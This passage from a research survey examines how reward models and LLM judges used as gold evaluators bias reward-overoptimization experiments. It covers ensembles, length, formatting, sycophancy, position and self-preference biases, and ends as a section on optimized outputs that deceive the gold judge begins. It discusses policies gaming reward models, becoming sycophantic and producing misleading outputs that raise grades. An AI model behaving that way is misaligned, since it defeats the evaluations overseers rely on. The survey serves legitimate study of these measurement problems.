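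To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, the peak gain fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$), but a straight line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2 = 0.990$), so these results don't settle the exact formula. The square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies. If the square-root formula continued to hold, achieving the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would require increasing the total to about 1.2 billion.

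The gold model could be badly wrong about human preferences and still produce this curve, because the theory concerns how quickly a proxy can learn the gold model's rankings, whether or not they match people's. The result applies to human feedback if people's preferences are about as easy to learn from comparisons as the Nemotron model's rankings. Aouad and colleagues leave testing this to future work. Their gold model comes from a different family than the proxies, which makes shared pretraining errors less likely, but the proxies can still learn its biases from the labels it gives their training data.

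### Twenty-five reward models of each size

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much reward models depend on random variation in training. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text the model sees. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

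The reward models were trained for three tasks. For summarizing Reddit posts, they learned from comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. For continuing a helpful dialogue, they learned from comparisons from Bai and colleagues. For summarizing news articles accurately, they learned from a dataset that labels whether one text follows from another. Gold rewards came from the public T5-XXL model, fine-tuned on the same data as the proxies. The table gives accuracy on held-out human labels.

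| Reward model | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 65.8% | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| 770M | 69.3% | 68.5% | 88.3% |
| 3B | 71.4% | 69.2% | 91.3% |
| T5-XXL (gold) | 79.5% | 71.5% | 92.9% |

The gold model agrees with human labels more often than proxies of every size on every task. On dialogue, it agrees in only about two more comparisons per hundred than the 3-billion-parameter proxies. Its lead is larger on Reddit summaries, but this may not be due to size alone, since the gold model started from a public checkpoint and the proxies started from models pretrained specifically for the study.

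Among the 25 reward models of one size, accuracy varied little, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. They looked interchangeable until Eisenstein and colleagues used each one to select the best of $n$ responses and had the others score its choices. For Reddit summaries and the 3-billion-parameter models, the average scores were:

| n | Score from the model that selected | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with a different pretraining seed |
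|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

All three scores start at the same value and separate as selection gets stronger. At $n=64$, the selecting model scores its choices 0.53 points higher than models with a different pretraining seed do. With a gold that shares its pretraining seed, the gap would be 0.25 points. Across the two preference tasks and all three sizes, the same-seed gap at the largest $n$ is 27% to 59% of the different-seed gap. A researcher who used a same-seed gold would miss the remaining 41% to 73% or so of the overestimate, even though the pretraining runs differed only in their seed.

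Even the gap between different pretraining seeds is probably too small, because all these models share an architecture, a text corpus and a set of human comparisons, and this test can't reveal errors that come from those. The pretraining seed still affected which responses the larger models selected, including those with 3 billion parameters. Given 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs chose the same one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for models from the same run.

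Held-out accuracy is therefore a weak guide to how a reward model behaves under optimization. Similarly, among Coste and colleagues' proxies, the model with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Choosing a gold evaluator only because it does well on a test set of ordinary responses would be risky.

### When a second evaluator disagrees

Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their gold reward model's errors might be correlated with the proxies' errors, because the gold and proxy models were trained on the same comparisons. They therefore added a second evaluator, a large PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on these comparisons, and prompted it to pick the better of two responses. For each prompt, they collected eight judgments in each order of presentation and took the majority. Because this was expensive, they used it only for policies optimized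 against the 3-billion-parameter proxies.

The two evaluators gave broadly similar rankings of the proxies. Under T5-XXL, summaries chosen by a single proxy had a win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy at $n=64$, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed and 90.0% for one whose members had different seeds. Under PaLM 2, single proxies were also significantly worse than ensembles on both preference tasks. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with a shared seed on summaries, but the two kinds didn't differ significantly on dialogue under best-of-n.

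The T5-XXL and PaLM 2 results agreed less on whether reinforcement learning had overoptimized the proxy. T5-XXL scores showed severe overoptimization against the smallest proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, the average score of Reddit summaries trained against a single 220-million-parameter proxy fell from −0.40 to −1.78. Against a 3-billion-parameter proxy, the same change raised the score from 0.79 to 1.73. But for policies trained against these largest proxies, PaLM 2 win rates fell as the KL divergence grew, which indicated more reward hacking than the T5-XXL scores did.

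Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned gold can overestimate a policy when the gold and the proxy were trained on the same preference data. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because PaLM 2 also differs from T5-XXL in pretraining and in how it judges, and a win rate can fall while an average score rises. The study has no human ratings of these policies to show which evaluator was right. At the least, the choice of gold affected the shape of the curve more than it affected the ranking of the methods.

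### Errors that every reward model shared

Both evaluators favored ensembles, but Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at the text the policies produced. They found five changes that ensembles hadn't prevented:

- In dialogue, the share of responses formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
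- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The same news summaries left out most of the specific numbers.

Every reward model in an ensemble tended to reward these changes, so combining the scores gave no protection. An ensemble helps when its members give a bad response different scores, but these models had learned similar associations from the same data and extrapolated them in the same way. For example, people had preferred slightly longer summaries on average, and the reward models kept rewarding extra length in summaries far longer than any in the comparisons.

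These results come from ensembles of 770-million-parameter models, so they don't directly show that the T5-XXL gold model made the same mistakes. But it may well have, because it learned from the same labels. Counting the lists and measuring the lengths revealed the changes without a reward model.

This also helps explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about ensembles. Their gold evaluator labeled the proxies' training data, so any regular preference in those labels was correct by definition. The flipped labels added errors, but these had no pattern that all five proxies could learn and exaggerate. Human comparisons contain such patterns, like the slight preference for longer summaries. The two studies also differ in models, tasks and training details, so the labels probably don't fully explain the different conclusions.

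### Choosing pretraining, data and size

If the gold only scores the policy, it should differ from the proxy in pretraining and preference data. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to evaluate policies trained against 1.3-billion-parameter OPT proxies. They compared a full ensemble with a design that uses less memory, in which one shared network feeds several small scoring layers, and found similar gold scores. A gold from the same family might fail to penalize errors common to OPT models, so repeating the comparison with a gold from another family would make the result more convincing.

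Splitting the human comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did, is an easy way to keep the gold and proxy models from learning the same accidental patterns in a sample. It can't reveal mistakes that appear in both halves, such as a preference that most labelers share. Bai and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive because the two sets of reward models might fail in the same ways. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both sets started from models pretrained on the same data, so the gap between proxy and gold scores may understate reward hacking.

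Splitting a dataset can leave the same flaw in both halves. For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked people to pick the more harmful of two responses, which produced many examples of bad behavior but little information about what an excellent reply to a dangerous request looks like. Early policies learned to recommend therapy and professional help in response to almost any sensitive question. Reward models trained on either half of this data would lack the same information about excellent replies, and neither would be good for evaluating a policy that had learned this habit.

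Independence also has a drawback, because the gold evaluator's scores may conflict with the preferences of the proxy's labelers even before any optimization. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring the gap on the starting policy's responses and tracking how it grows, as in the table of seeds above. They can't correct for it fully because two sets of labelers may agree about ordinary responses but differ about unusual ones.

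Choosing a gold evaluator from a different model family is less useful when that evaluator also labels the training data. Detecting preferences inherited through those labels requires an evaluator that took no part in the labeling.

A larger gold model is still useful. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust, and that policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter model. But size is a poor substitute for independence from the proxy. A somewhat smaller gold model that shares neither the proxy's pretraining nor its comparisons is probably a better choice than a very large one that shares both, if it predicts human choices about as well.

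### Length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurements of reward-model biases. It tested five open reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, at the time. None of the five served as the gold evaluator in the studies above, so the results show how large such biases can be but can't be used to correct those studies' curves.

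To isolate the effect of length, Fein and colleagues measured each reward model's preference for correct over incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, using a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An older model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer at about chance level when it was short but much more often when it was long. Several newer models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

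A gold evaluator's length bias can change direction between tests. The top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, penalized padding in the mathematics problems, but its scores correlated positively with length across RewardBench 2, at 0.27. The DeBERTa model's correlation was 0.61. Best-of-n selects among responses to the same prompt, so the relevant measure is the correlation within each prompt, which averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

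A modest length bias can still move the peak of a gold curve far. With the made-up values used earlier, the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues gives a true score of $d(1-0.25d)$. This example assumes that optimization lengthens responses in proportion to $d$, and that the gold evaluator adds or subtracts $0.5d$ because of length.

| Effect of length on the gold | KL divergence at the gold's peak | Approximate n | Gold score at that point | True score at that point |
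|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+0.5d$ | 9 nats | 22,000 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| None | 4 nats | 150 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $-0.5d$ | 1 nat | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the gold evaluator gives a bonus for length, its score peaks beyond the 12,500 samples that Coste and colleagues drew, so an experiment of that size would only show the score rising. If it penalizes length, its score would indicate overoptimization after about six samples, while the responses are still improving. Stopping at either peak loses a quarter of the available gain.

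A preference for length is not always clearly a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are overrepresented among those annotators choose, and cites an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in large-scale human voting. A gold reward model that favors length may therefore be accurately reproducing its labelers' preferences. Whether that is an error depends on whether "what people want" means what they pick in a quick comparison or what they would endorse after reading carefully.

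### Formatting

Reward models can also favor a response for its formatting or punctuation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as possible biases, and measures each by counting the relevant characters. Researchers could count the same characters in a policy's responses throughout optimization to see whether formatting changes as the gold score rises.

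A formatting bias distorts the gold curve differently from a length bias, because the formatting bonus stops growing once every response is formatted that way. If a gold evaluator adds half a standard deviation to any response written as a list, the rise from 8% to 50% of responses that Eisenstein and colleagues saw would lift the average gold score by 0.21 standard deviations. The gold curve would rise too steeply at first and then flatten, which might look like ordinary diminishing returns.

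### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement over accuracy by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so an ideal model would agree with every correct suggestion and reject every wrong one.

The last column of the table estimates how each model's scores would change if a policy stopped correcting users and started agreeing with their mistakes. It gives the share of such changes that would raise the score minus the share that would lower it, assuming the measured rates carry over. A perfect gold evaluator would have a value of −100 points.

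| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with correct suggestion | Net effect of switching to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | +27 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | +17 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | −14 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | −38 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | −53 points |

If either of the first two models were the gold evaluator, a policy that became sycophantic would appear to improve. With any of the other three, the policy's score would fall, but by less than its quality did. The effect on the overall curve also depends on how many prompts contain a mistaken suggestion. If only one in twenty does, even complete failure on those prompts would barely change the average, so a researcher interested in sycophancy should plot their scores separately.

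*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a check that suits best-of-n. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, it samples 64 responses that agree with the user and 64 that correct the user, then compares their scores. Averages over many responses are more informative than a single pair, and the upper tails also matter because best-of-n selects from them. Running this test on a candidate gold evaluator before the experiment would show which prompts it rewards agreement on.

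### Confidence and writing style

All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A gold evaluator with this bias would reward a policy for dropping its caveats, whether or not its answers had become more reliable. It would also penalize training that taught the policy to admit uncertainty. The election example from Bai and colleagues is an extreme case, since the losing response only admitted ignorance.

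The same study found that scores depend slightly on how closely a response resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but for some models they were between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. A fixed bias toward the policy's own style would shift the whole curve without changing its shape, but the shape changes if optimization moves the policy toward or away from a style that the gold evaluator scores higher.

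### Removing a bias from the gold

Researchers might try to correct a gold evaluator's biases before using it. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, took the difference as a direction for length, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the length bias and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the biases against answers that express doubt and toward answers in certain positions.

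The method didn't work for agreement with users. Removing the agreement direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other problems, apparently because the models represent useful and harmful agreement in much the same way. The preference for particular writing styles also seems too closely tied to content for a single correction of this kind to work.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated features, correcting for length alone can redirect optimization toward the others, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. A gold evaluator can pass these remaining preferences on to the proxies when it labels their training data, so the agreement and confidence tests need repeating after a length correction.

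## Prompted language models as the gold

A researcher can change an LLM judge's criteria by rewriting its prompt, whereas correcting a reward model's biases means changing its weights or internal activations. The judge also doesn't need to be trained on preference data, and it often comes from a different model family than the proxy. But its verdicts depend on many more choices than a reward model's scores do, and they are harder to reproduce.

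### Turning a judge into a fixed evaluator

The prompt contains the user's request, one or two responses, the criteria, and the format for the verdict. The model may still not give a usable verdict. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT often replied that neither response was better, although the prompt told it to choose. They made words such as "Neither" less likely in its output, or asked for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false field.

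A judge can grade each response on its own or choose between a response and a baseline. Grading avoids any effect of presentation order, but many responses get the same grade. Pairwise choice can separate responses that would tie, but the win rate only has meaning relative to the baseline, so the baseline responses have to stay the same across checkpoints. They can come from the starting policy, people or another model.

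Temperature controls how random the judge's output is. At temperature 0, the judge always picks the most likely next word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Researchers who use a higher temperature often sample several verdicts and take the majority. If a judge picks response A in 70% of samples, a majority of five samples picks it 84% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors when A is the better response and increases them when A is worse.

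Many judges run on a provider's servers, and Norman and colleagues warn that providers change these models, sometimes without notice. If the judge changes partway through an experiment, the gold curve may bend for that reason alone. Saving every response and scoring them all within a short period reduces this risk. Using an open-weight judge, or a reward model whose weights the researcher has stored, avoids it.

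*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) offers an example of a complete protocol. GPT-5.1 judges each pair of responses in both orders, at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and a response wins only if the two verdicts agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges a subsample of 50 queries as a check.

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues ran several times, Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest preference for one position in the prompt.

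### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

AlpacaFarm provides a pool of prompted language models to simulate human feedback, in addition to the reward model that Coste and colleagues used as their gold. Dubois and colleagues wanted methods that worked well in the simulation to also work well with real human feedback.

The pool contains 13 simulated annotators. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many comparisons the model judges at once. One GPT-4 annotator is prompted to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. All 13 run at temperature 1, and the two responses appear in random order. The pool's verdicts matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. Its labels cost about \$12 per 1,000 comparisons,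 while human labels cost \$300.

When the pool labels training data, Dubois and colleagues also flip 25% of its verdicts. They do this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, half of which match the original verdict on average. This halves the labels' average lean toward the better response, so a proxy needs at least four times as many comparisons to estimate that lean equally well. The study's 10,000 noisy comparisons are therefore equivalent to at most about 2,500 clean ones.

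Dubois and colleagues started with LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. They used this policy to generate pairs of responses to 10,000 further instructions, and had the pairs labeled separately by 16 crowdworkers, by the noisy pool and by a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. They trained a proxy reward model on each set of labels and optimized policies against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n responses. Each label source also judged the policies optimized using its labels, by comparing their responses with Davinci003's on 805 instructions. The noisy pool did this without the label flips.

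With human feedback and with the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. PPO peaked after only 40 to 80 steps. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, in sharp contrast to the human results.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to label consistency. They estimated each source's variance as the rate at which one annotation disagreed with the majority of three others. A source with low variance is easier for a proxy to learn, which leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit. They ran further tests, using best-of-n only, to separate the effects of the flips and the varied prompts.

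| Source of training labels | Variance | Win rate under stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Rises, then falls |
| 13 annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Rises, then falls |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 0.26 | Keeps rising (best-of-n) |
| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% flipped | Not given | Seems to rise, then fall (best-of-n) |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 0.10 | Keeps rising |

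The label flips account for most of the effect, and varied prompts alone didn't produce a fall. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization, so the simulated curves match the human ones partly by design. The tests show that random label noise can cause a fall, but not that it causes the fall in human data, where labelers also share biases.

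The curve under the single prompt may have risen because cleaner labels produced a better proxy, so that the policies really did keep improving. Or the policies may have got worse in ways that the GPT-4 prompt didn't penalize. Crowdworkers gave a PPO policy trained on the GPT-4 labels for 30 steps a win rate of 50%, compared with 44% for the starting policy, so at least some of the improvement was real. That result doesn't show whether the policies kept improving under stronger optimization.

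The gap between the gold evaluator and human judgment was clearer with the noisy pool. PPO raised the win rate under the simulated annotators by ten points, from 36.7% to 46.8%. But when crowdworkers judged the best policy trained this way, it won 43% of the time, slightly less often than the starting policy.

Yet the simulation's ranking of training methods and existing models had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human experiments. Each method was retrained on human feedback before people judged it, so the comparison tests whether the simulation can identify a good method. A simulated gold can identify good methods well and still greatly overstate how much a particular policy has improved.

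### GPT-4 win rates without a proxy score

The noise in AlpacaFarm acts through a proxy reward model, but some training methods don't use a separate one. Direct alignment algorithms adjust the policy straight from preference data. They treat the policy's own probabilities as an implicit reward,

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the trained policy closer to it. Training raises this reward for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such algorithms, which differ in how they treat the margin $m$ between the two rewards. DPO minimizes $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so a larger margin always helps. IPO minimizes $(m-1)^2$, which penalizes margins above 1 as well as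 below. SLiC minimizes $\max(0,1-m)$ and ignores any margin beyond 1.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\lambda$ for each combination of algorithm and size. They trained each of the 63 resulting configurations for one pass through the data, with four intermediate checkpoints. The gold evaluator was a date-stamped version of GPT-4 Turbo. For each of 256 held-out posts, it chose between the policy's summary and a human-written one, shown in random order.

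For all three algorithms, win rates rose with the KL divergence at first and then fell. Many runs with a loose constraint did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model was more robust and showed little or no decline under IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, with the win rate in place of the gold score. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in the win rate but don't identify the exact curve. The fitted constants can't be compared with those of Gao and colleagues, because a win rate must lie between 0% and 100%, while their gold score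 is unbounded.

With 256 prompts, the 95% interval for a win rate near 50% is ±6.1 percentage points, so a difference of three or four points between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance. The hump is convincing because it appears across many configurations, but the peak of any single run is known only roughly.

A scalar gold would have shown how much worse the summaries became, whereas a win rate only shows how often GPT-4 preferred the human-written ones. If the study had also included an explicit proxy trained on the gold's labels, researchers could have compared the two scores on the same outputs. The closest substitute for that proxy is the implicit reward, but for DPO and SLiC its accuracy on preference data had almost no relationship with the win rate. The study has no gap between proxy and gold scores to measure, so "overoptimization" here means that the win rate falls as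 the policy moves further from the reference policy.

People supplied the training comparisons and GPT-4 supplied the scores, so part of the fall could also reflect disagreement between the two. Rafailov and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the judge. With a finite set of comparisons, many policies have the same training loss, and some of them give high probability to responses that aren't in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits its probability between those two minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which isn't in the data.

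### Position

The judges in both studies are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current judges. One example is position bias, a tendency to favor a response because it comes first or second. In the older studies that Norman and colleagues cite, swapping the order of the responses changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with expert preferences. They showed each pair of responses in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would pick the first response half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of that, while GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The researchers switched off the judges' step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the results may not apply to judges that reason first.

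A low figure on one task doesn't guarantee a low figure on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of summaries. It chose the second response in both orders in 794 of them, and the first in both orders in only one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found the opposite tendency across its judges. When they compared overall quality, they chose the first response in both orders for 16.4% of pairs and the second for 5.4%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests responses containing advertising, swapping the order caused errors in 31.4% of verdicts on average across eight judges, and in 24.4% for the best judge.

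*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs. In an overoptimization curve, the bias therefore matters most when the policy and the baseline are about equally good.

The following example shows how position bias and its corrections affect a curve. Suppose a judge adds one point to whichever response comes first, so it picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time. The policy's lead over the baseline then falls from one point to zero. The table uses the Bradley–Terry model and treats the judge's two verdicts on a pair as independent.

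| Protocol | Win rate before | Win rate after | Measured fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| Policy's response always first | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| Both orders, verdicts averaged | 69.0% | 50.0% | 19.0 |
| Both orders, split verdicts discarded | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 |

Position bias makes the measured decline too small when the two responses are always shown in the same order. Averaging over both orders restores a 50% win rate for equal responses, but the measured decline is still too small because some verdicts depend on position instead of quality. Discarding split verdicts exaggerates the decline because it keeps the pairs with the clearest verdicts. None of these protocols changes where the peak occurs if the bias stays constant. Randomizing the order gives the same average as using both orders, with half as many judgments but more sampling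 noise.

For judges that give a numerical preference, *AgentLens* (2026) separates the real preference from the order effect by scoring each pair in both orders. It takes half the difference between the two scores as the real preference and half their sum as the order effect. In its comparisons of coding agents, the order effect was secondary, and all five metrics kept their direction when the order was swapped.

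A judge's position bias may not stay constant. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges correctly called a tie between identical plain answers in either order. Order effects appeared only when one answer contained what looked like a citation. For GPT-5.5, the win rate of the answer with citations differed by 2.7 points between the two orders. A policy can pick up new formatting during optimization, so researchers should measure position bias on responses from late checkpoints as well as from the starting policy.

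### Length

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators chose the longer response 64% of the time, and its crowdworkers 62%. Forty steps of PPO on human feedback lengthened the average response from 278 to 683 characters. If what people want is what crowdworkers choose, the simulated annotators' preference for length was about right.

For newer judges, the measured length bias depends heavily on the method. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench responses with the judge's verdict and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* compared how often judges and people favored the longer response. GPT-4o-mini favored it by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points, although both had looked almost unbiased by the correlation measure. Two smaller judges favored longer responses slightly less than people did. The two studies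 used different tasks and prompts, but their results differ enough that a near-zero correlation on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge is safe to use as a gold.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality more directly with two tests. The first pads a response without adding content, so a judge that scores only quality should have no preference or prefer the original. The second cuts a response short, so the longer version is more complete. Three of the five judges preferred the padded version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude scored −0.12. All four of these judges chose the complete response over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they can recognize missing content even though three of them also favor padding.

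When the proxy also rewards length, a judge that favors longer responses hides overoptimization. Suppose the policy's lead in quality over the baseline falls from 1 point to 0.5 while its responses become 200 words longer than the baseline's. If the judge adds 0.3 points per 100 extra words, the policy's win rate rises from 73% to 75%.

Length-controlled win rates are the usual correction. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the method, which fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences partly from length, then removes the length term. This made win rates harder to manipulate by adding words and brought model rankings closer to those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses. In the example, perfect length control would give a win rate of 62% and reveal the decline.

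But length control can also exaggerate a decline. If people value the extra words half as much as the judge does, the win rate based on human preferences would be 69%, and the corrected figure of 62% would be too low. The same paper cites evidence that longer responses win mostly because they contain more information, which people may well want. An alternative method, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a baseline response of similar length.

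Controlling length during training doesn't solve the problem either. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made overoptimization worse.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favor responses written by itself or by related models. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own responses highly simply because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a response gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same response gets from other judges, and adjusts for the position of each response.

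Recent measurements of judges' bias toward related models are mostly small and differ in direction. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much more three large judges favored smaller models from their own families than the other judges did. Gemma favored its own family by 3.8 percentage points and Llama by 2.6, while Qwen rated its own family lower by 2.8. In *AgentLens*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same contests between two agents, one built on each model. Switching judges moved the average score by about 4% of the full range, but both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent.

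*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had an independent standard, because a program could check whether the models had used software tools correctly. GPT-5.4 overrated its own outputs by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Its errors on four other models' outputs ranged from −2.4 to +3.4 points, so its error on its own outputs wasn't unusual. The study couldn't rule out self-preference on one metric, the accuracy of a sequence of tool calls, where GPT-5.4 overrated its own outputs by 17.2 points.

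A judge's bias toward the policy's family, like a reward model's bias toward a writing style, changes the shape of the curve only when optimization changes the policy's style. Using the starting policy's responses as the baseline removes most of the constant bias, since it affects both sides equally at the start. If the proxy comes from the judge's family, the policy may move toward a style that both are biased toward, which hides overoptimization. If the policy moves away from a style the judge is biased toward, the score falls faster than quality does, which exaggerates overoptimization. Order swapping and length control don't correct for either effect, so the best protection is a judge from a different family from both the policy and the proxy.

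### Style over correctness

Judges also make mistakes when a wrong answer looks better than a right one. Norman and colleagues compared judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, and on JudgeBench, where the labels show which answer is objectively correct. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the label.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
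| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

The five judges agree with human preferences at almost the same rate, but their error rates on correctness range from about 4% to 34%. A researcher who chose a gold by its agreement with human preferences could easily pick one that misses a third of the errors in the correctness pairs. The gap also shows how much judges have improved since GPT-4o, at least on questions they can work out themselves.

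Optimization makes this weakness worse by producing more responses that look good but are wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of answers about images. These judges tended to favor the more informative answer, even though it was the wrong choice in 32% of the comparisons. Their accuracy was above 65% overall, but only slightly better than chance when the researchers raised the share of these misleading comparisons to 50%. If the two accuracies were 65% and 52%, the judges would have been right on about 88% of the ordinary comparisons and only 16% of the misleading ones. A judge like that would give rising scores to a policy that was learning to write detailed but incorrect answers.

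Giving the judge a reference answer helps, since *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without one tend to give too much credit to wrong answers. But a judge that relies only on the reference may reject correct answers that the reference leaves out, which could exaggerate overoptimization if the policy learns to give such answers. Weak judges can also be unreliable even with a reference. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the correct answer in its grading prompt but still warns that less capable judges may accept very long wrong answers.

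As with ensembles of reward models, combining several judges does little to correct errors they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases where a separate scoring model confidently disagreed with the reference label. In 82 of 83 such cases, the median verdict of three language models matched the scoring model's answer. None of the study's panels clearly beat its best single judge. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, but if they are right, a gold built from all three judges would have repeated almost all of these mistakes.

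## When optimized outputs deceive the gold judge

Most of the responses in those tests came from models that nobody had trained to score well with the judge. But optimization can produce text that misleads even the gold evaluator, so the gold score rises while the responses get worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, in an experiment modeled on that of Gao and colleagues. "Deception" here means false content in a response that raises its grade, whether or not the policy can be said to intend anything.

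### Proxies that learn the gold's reasoning

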